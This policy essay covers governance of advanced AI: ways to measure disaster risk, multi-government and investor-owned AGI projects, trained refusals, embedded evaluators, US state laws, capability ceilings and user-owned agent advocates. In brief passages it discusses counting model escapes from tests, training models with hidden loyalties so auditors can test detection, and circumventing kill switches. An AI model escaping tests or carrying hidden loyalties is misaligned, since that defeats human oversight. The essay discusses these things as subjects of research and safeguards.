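Researchers can measure the steps that lead to a disaster instead:

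- AISI could run the same model against the same network with and without human defenders. The NCSC says that today's attacking agents are "noisy" and easy to detect, so the difference may be large.
- In biology, researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task, let a randomly chosen half use an AI without safeguards, and compare how many in each group succeed.
- Companies could report how often their models escape from tests, together with the number of tests. Four escapes in a thousand tests would be much more worrying than four in ten million.
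- Governments could track how quickly organisations install repairs, and compare this with the time open models take to catch up.

The chance of a power grab is harder to study, because people who might attempt one won't volunteer to be studied. But one team could train models with hidden loyalties to a fictional executive, and independent auditors could try to detect them. If the auditors found 95 out of 100, that would be a good reason to lower g, although a real plotter might hide a loyalty better. Regulators could also count how many people would have to cooperate before a company's leaders could use its best model without safeguards. g should be higher for a company that would need two people than for one that would need two hundred.

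Exercises with real officials, military officers and company staff could test the assumption that rivals reduce g to g/n. In some exercises, all the institutions would depend on one AI provider, and in others on two or five. The organisers would secretly tell a provider's leaders to try to take control, then record how often the other participants noticed and stopped them in time. If the attempts succeeded at least as often with five providers as with one, the case for spreading capability to prevent tyranny would be much weaker.

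## Whether a few AI systems can answer to many people

Even if only a few organisations can build the most powerful AI, many people might still share control of it. Most democracies have a single army, but their generals cannot declare war or set their own budgets. If advanced AI could be controlled in a similar way, people would face a less stark choice between the safety of having few developers and the freedom of having many.

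One way to judge such an arrangement is to ask who can refuse to go along with a decision and what happens if they do. An adviser who objects may lose the job without changing the decision, but a court can stop it as long as the people with the weapons obey the court.

### One project run by several governments

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their AI companies into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that the expected benefits are smaller than they look. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could also slow that race, and a merger would remove the companies' competitive reason to look for flaws in each other's systems. Thieves would have fewer sites to attack, but the project would be a more tempting target. A bigger lead over China might give the United States time to pause, unless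 China responded by merging its own projects. Officials who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

The main drawback of merging Western AI projects into one is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best AI to keep up with each other, whereas a single project could keep its best AI to itself. Rules could require the project to license its models to many firms, but Forethought points out that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. An engineer who refused an order would have no other Western lab to join. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain.

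A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more favourable to a project shared by several governments. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the consortium of countries that built a global satellite network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

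The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions, which would need only a simple majority, alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could therefore block a major decision.

Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought all 23%, and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or about 67.5%. The United States could then win a two-thirds vote alone, and only the rule about six founders would restrain it. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that rule.

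The proposal also includes measures meant to make a refusal hard to ignore. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it without the consent of six founders. But an AI has to be decrypted to run, and a government that controlled a working data centre might copy the model or disconnect the kill switch before its partners could react.

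No such project exists. If one did, it would protect the founding governments from one another, but less than a tenth of the world's people live in those nine countries. It would protect citizens from their own government only indirectly, if the other founders objected to what that government was doing.

### Buying a say

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that build advanced AI. The host government, probably the United States, could still forbid unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. The companies and the government could therefore refuse each other. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several.

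An American national project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. Bostrom compares it with open investment using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person owns everything. The national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. This favors open investment, but both distributions are extremely unequal, and someone with no savings to invest would have no power to refuse anything.

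Owning a share of the profits also differs from having control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares, all of them special, and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says both votes and profits should ideally be spread widely, but founders may not agree to that.

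Foreign investors would also need protection from the host government. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys with which to send regular messages to the data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the AI, so no single country could make demands by threatening to shut it down.

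Part of this already exists, since anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, although a few people hold the controlling stakes. The keys and the promises against seizure are only proposals. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful shareholders would defend the companies against confiscation, but the same shareholders might fight just as hard against safety rules that cut profits. If AI advanced too quickly for ordinary regulation, Bostrom thinks company and government would need to work unusually closely. That would make it harder for either to refuse the other, and an alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company is one of the likelier routes to a power grab.

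### Training models to refuse

These plans rely on people to refuse, but developers can also train AI to refuse, so that an AI workforce would disobey someone attempting a coup, as human soldiers and officials sometimes have. Anthropic already does this to some extent. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which it uses in training, tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Forethought's draft treaty would go further by forbidding AI that is loyal to any one person or country.

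The protection offered by a model's refusals is only as strong as the limits on the people who control its training. A company's leaders can retrain the model. A ruler might need years to replace a mutinous army, but a developer could alter a model's behaviour much faster. A customer whom Claude refuses can also try another model, or split the plan into requests that seem harmless. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so it does not settle how a specialised model for an army would behave.

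Trained refusals would therefore protect the public much better if nobody could change them alone. The draft treaty treats any such change as a major decision, which at least four founders could block if the treaty included the rule about six. Without a treaty, a company could require several officers to approve any change and let outsiders check which model it was running.

### Evaluators inside the labs

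Outsiders have begun to do some of this checking. The nonprofit METR, which assesses dangerous AI capabilities, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed no information important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed.

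Evaluators have since gained more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to let outsiders see roughly what the company's own risk teams see. By October 2026, six METR staff had access similar to employees', according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

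Redactions can seriously limit what the public learns from an outside assessment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to tell readers about this removal. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, so competition gave it a reason for secrecy, even though competition also gives customers a choice. A single government project would not have that reason, but it could keep the same evidence secret on national security grounds.

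An evaluator can refuse to endorse a company's safety claims, but the company can release its model anyway. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for authorities that can close a bank. Anthropic invited METR in, and a company that disliked METR's findings might not renew the invitation. Both companies rely on METR, so a danger METR missed could go unnoticed at both. Evaluators protect people's agency by giving voters and legislators information they would otherwise lack, but others have to act on it.

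*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in legislation. They include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. Such a law could give evaluators the right to enter AI companies and let a regulator stop a company that failed their tests.

### State laws and Washington's early access

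American states have so far concentrated on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main laws:

| State | When it applies | What large AI developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
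| New York | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | From January 2027 | Meet similar duties, and pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Whistleblower protection lets employees speak up without losing their jobs, which is valuable when few people know what a lab is doing. But the penalties are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A company could decide that breaking the law was worth the fine. These laws also do little about a gradual loss of human influence.

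The federal government has used much stronger powers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The article also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

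A company can therefore decline to join the framework, but the government can still stop its product. This is real public power over a private developer, and it could prevent a disaster, but nobody is in a position to refuse the government. Congress and the courts cannot easily judge whether officials are using the framework fairly if they don't know how it works, and The Information reported in November that the administration would not disclose this (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

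Officials could abuse such a system by approving models from friendly companies and delaying those from critics. They would also have up to a month with an AI that their opponents could not use. Both dangers would be smaller if experts who work for Congress and the courts had the same early access, and if any order to withdraw a model expired unless a judge renewed it.

### A ceiling that developers set

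On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the central argument that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a reason not to hand over control even to an AI with excellent values.

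A limit needs a measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had suggested *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in fragments and gives each possible next fragment a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

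The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss, a score where lower is better, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1, as if the model had gone from choosing among 2.7 equally likely text fragments to choosing among 2.1. Because such a small change in loss accompanied such a large change in ability, developers would have to set and measure any limit very precisely.

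Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but pointed out that the score ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 may mean different things at different companies.

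Better measures could solve some of these problems, but they would not settle who enforces the limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*.

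That is a little unfair, because a public promise gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to. But no shared limit is in force, and only the developers could refuse to cross one. A company that feared losing its lead could raise its own limit, and the public would have no way to object. An agreement among the leading companies might also benefit them commercially if it kept newcomers from overtaking them. Kaplan's reply at least includes outside evaluators, who could measure every company's models on the same hidden text.

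### The Manchester Compact

Governments could turn such promises into obligations. In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

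The compact is only a proposal, and the G20 has no inspectors or court to enforce it. The G20 normally acts by consensus, so a government that objected could weaken the text or stay out. Britain could bind its own companies by law, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first. If the talks were slow, British voters could be left with neither an international agreement nor a domestic law.

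Even a dictator could keep a promise of human control over AI, as long as the AI obeyed him. The compact would protect ordinary people's agency much better if governments also promised to keep their own use of AI subject to courts and elected legislatures, but the governments that most need this rule would be the least likely to accept it.

### Agents that people own

All these plans try to control powerful AI from above. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) start with the individual user. They expect people to do most things online through AI agents, which will choose products, read the news and answer messages for them. By default, these will be *platform agents*, which companies such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI control and design to serve their own interests. An *agent advocate* would work only for its user, as a lawyer works for a client.

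Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel. A platform agent might favour hotels that pay its owner a commission, and it would be hard to replace after years of learning the user's habits. An advocate would search for the best deal and could take its records to another provider. Advocates could also help people act together, for example by arranging for a whole group to leave a social network on the same day, so that nobody has to leave alone and lose touch with friends.

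Users could then refuse a company's terms without giving up the service. The company's obvious response would be to block their agents, so Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to forbid such blocking. They also want common technical standards, as well as publicly funded computing power and AI models so that an advocate doesn't have to depend on a model its owner could withdraw. Open-weight models already provide some independence, but most of the legal and technical system the plan needs does not yet exist.

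Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Companies that begin by serving users may later find it more profitable to exploit them. The plan also needs capable models that no platform can take back, so it carries the same risk of misuse as open-weight models.

Governments could capture this system as well. To prevent fraud, Kapoor and colleagues would give agents digital credentials and route their transactions through clearinghouses, which would check for manipulation and collusion. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would have only one job. But a government with the power to revoke credentials could shut a dissident's agent out of shops, banks and messaging services at once. Several independent issuers, and a right to appeal before losing a credential,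 would make this harder.

Advocates would mainly protect people's agency as consumers and readers. They could help a million people organise a boycott or write to their representatives, but they could not stop a training run or recall a missile. Whoever controlled the most powerful systems would still make those decisions, and people would need votes, courts or kill switches to block them.
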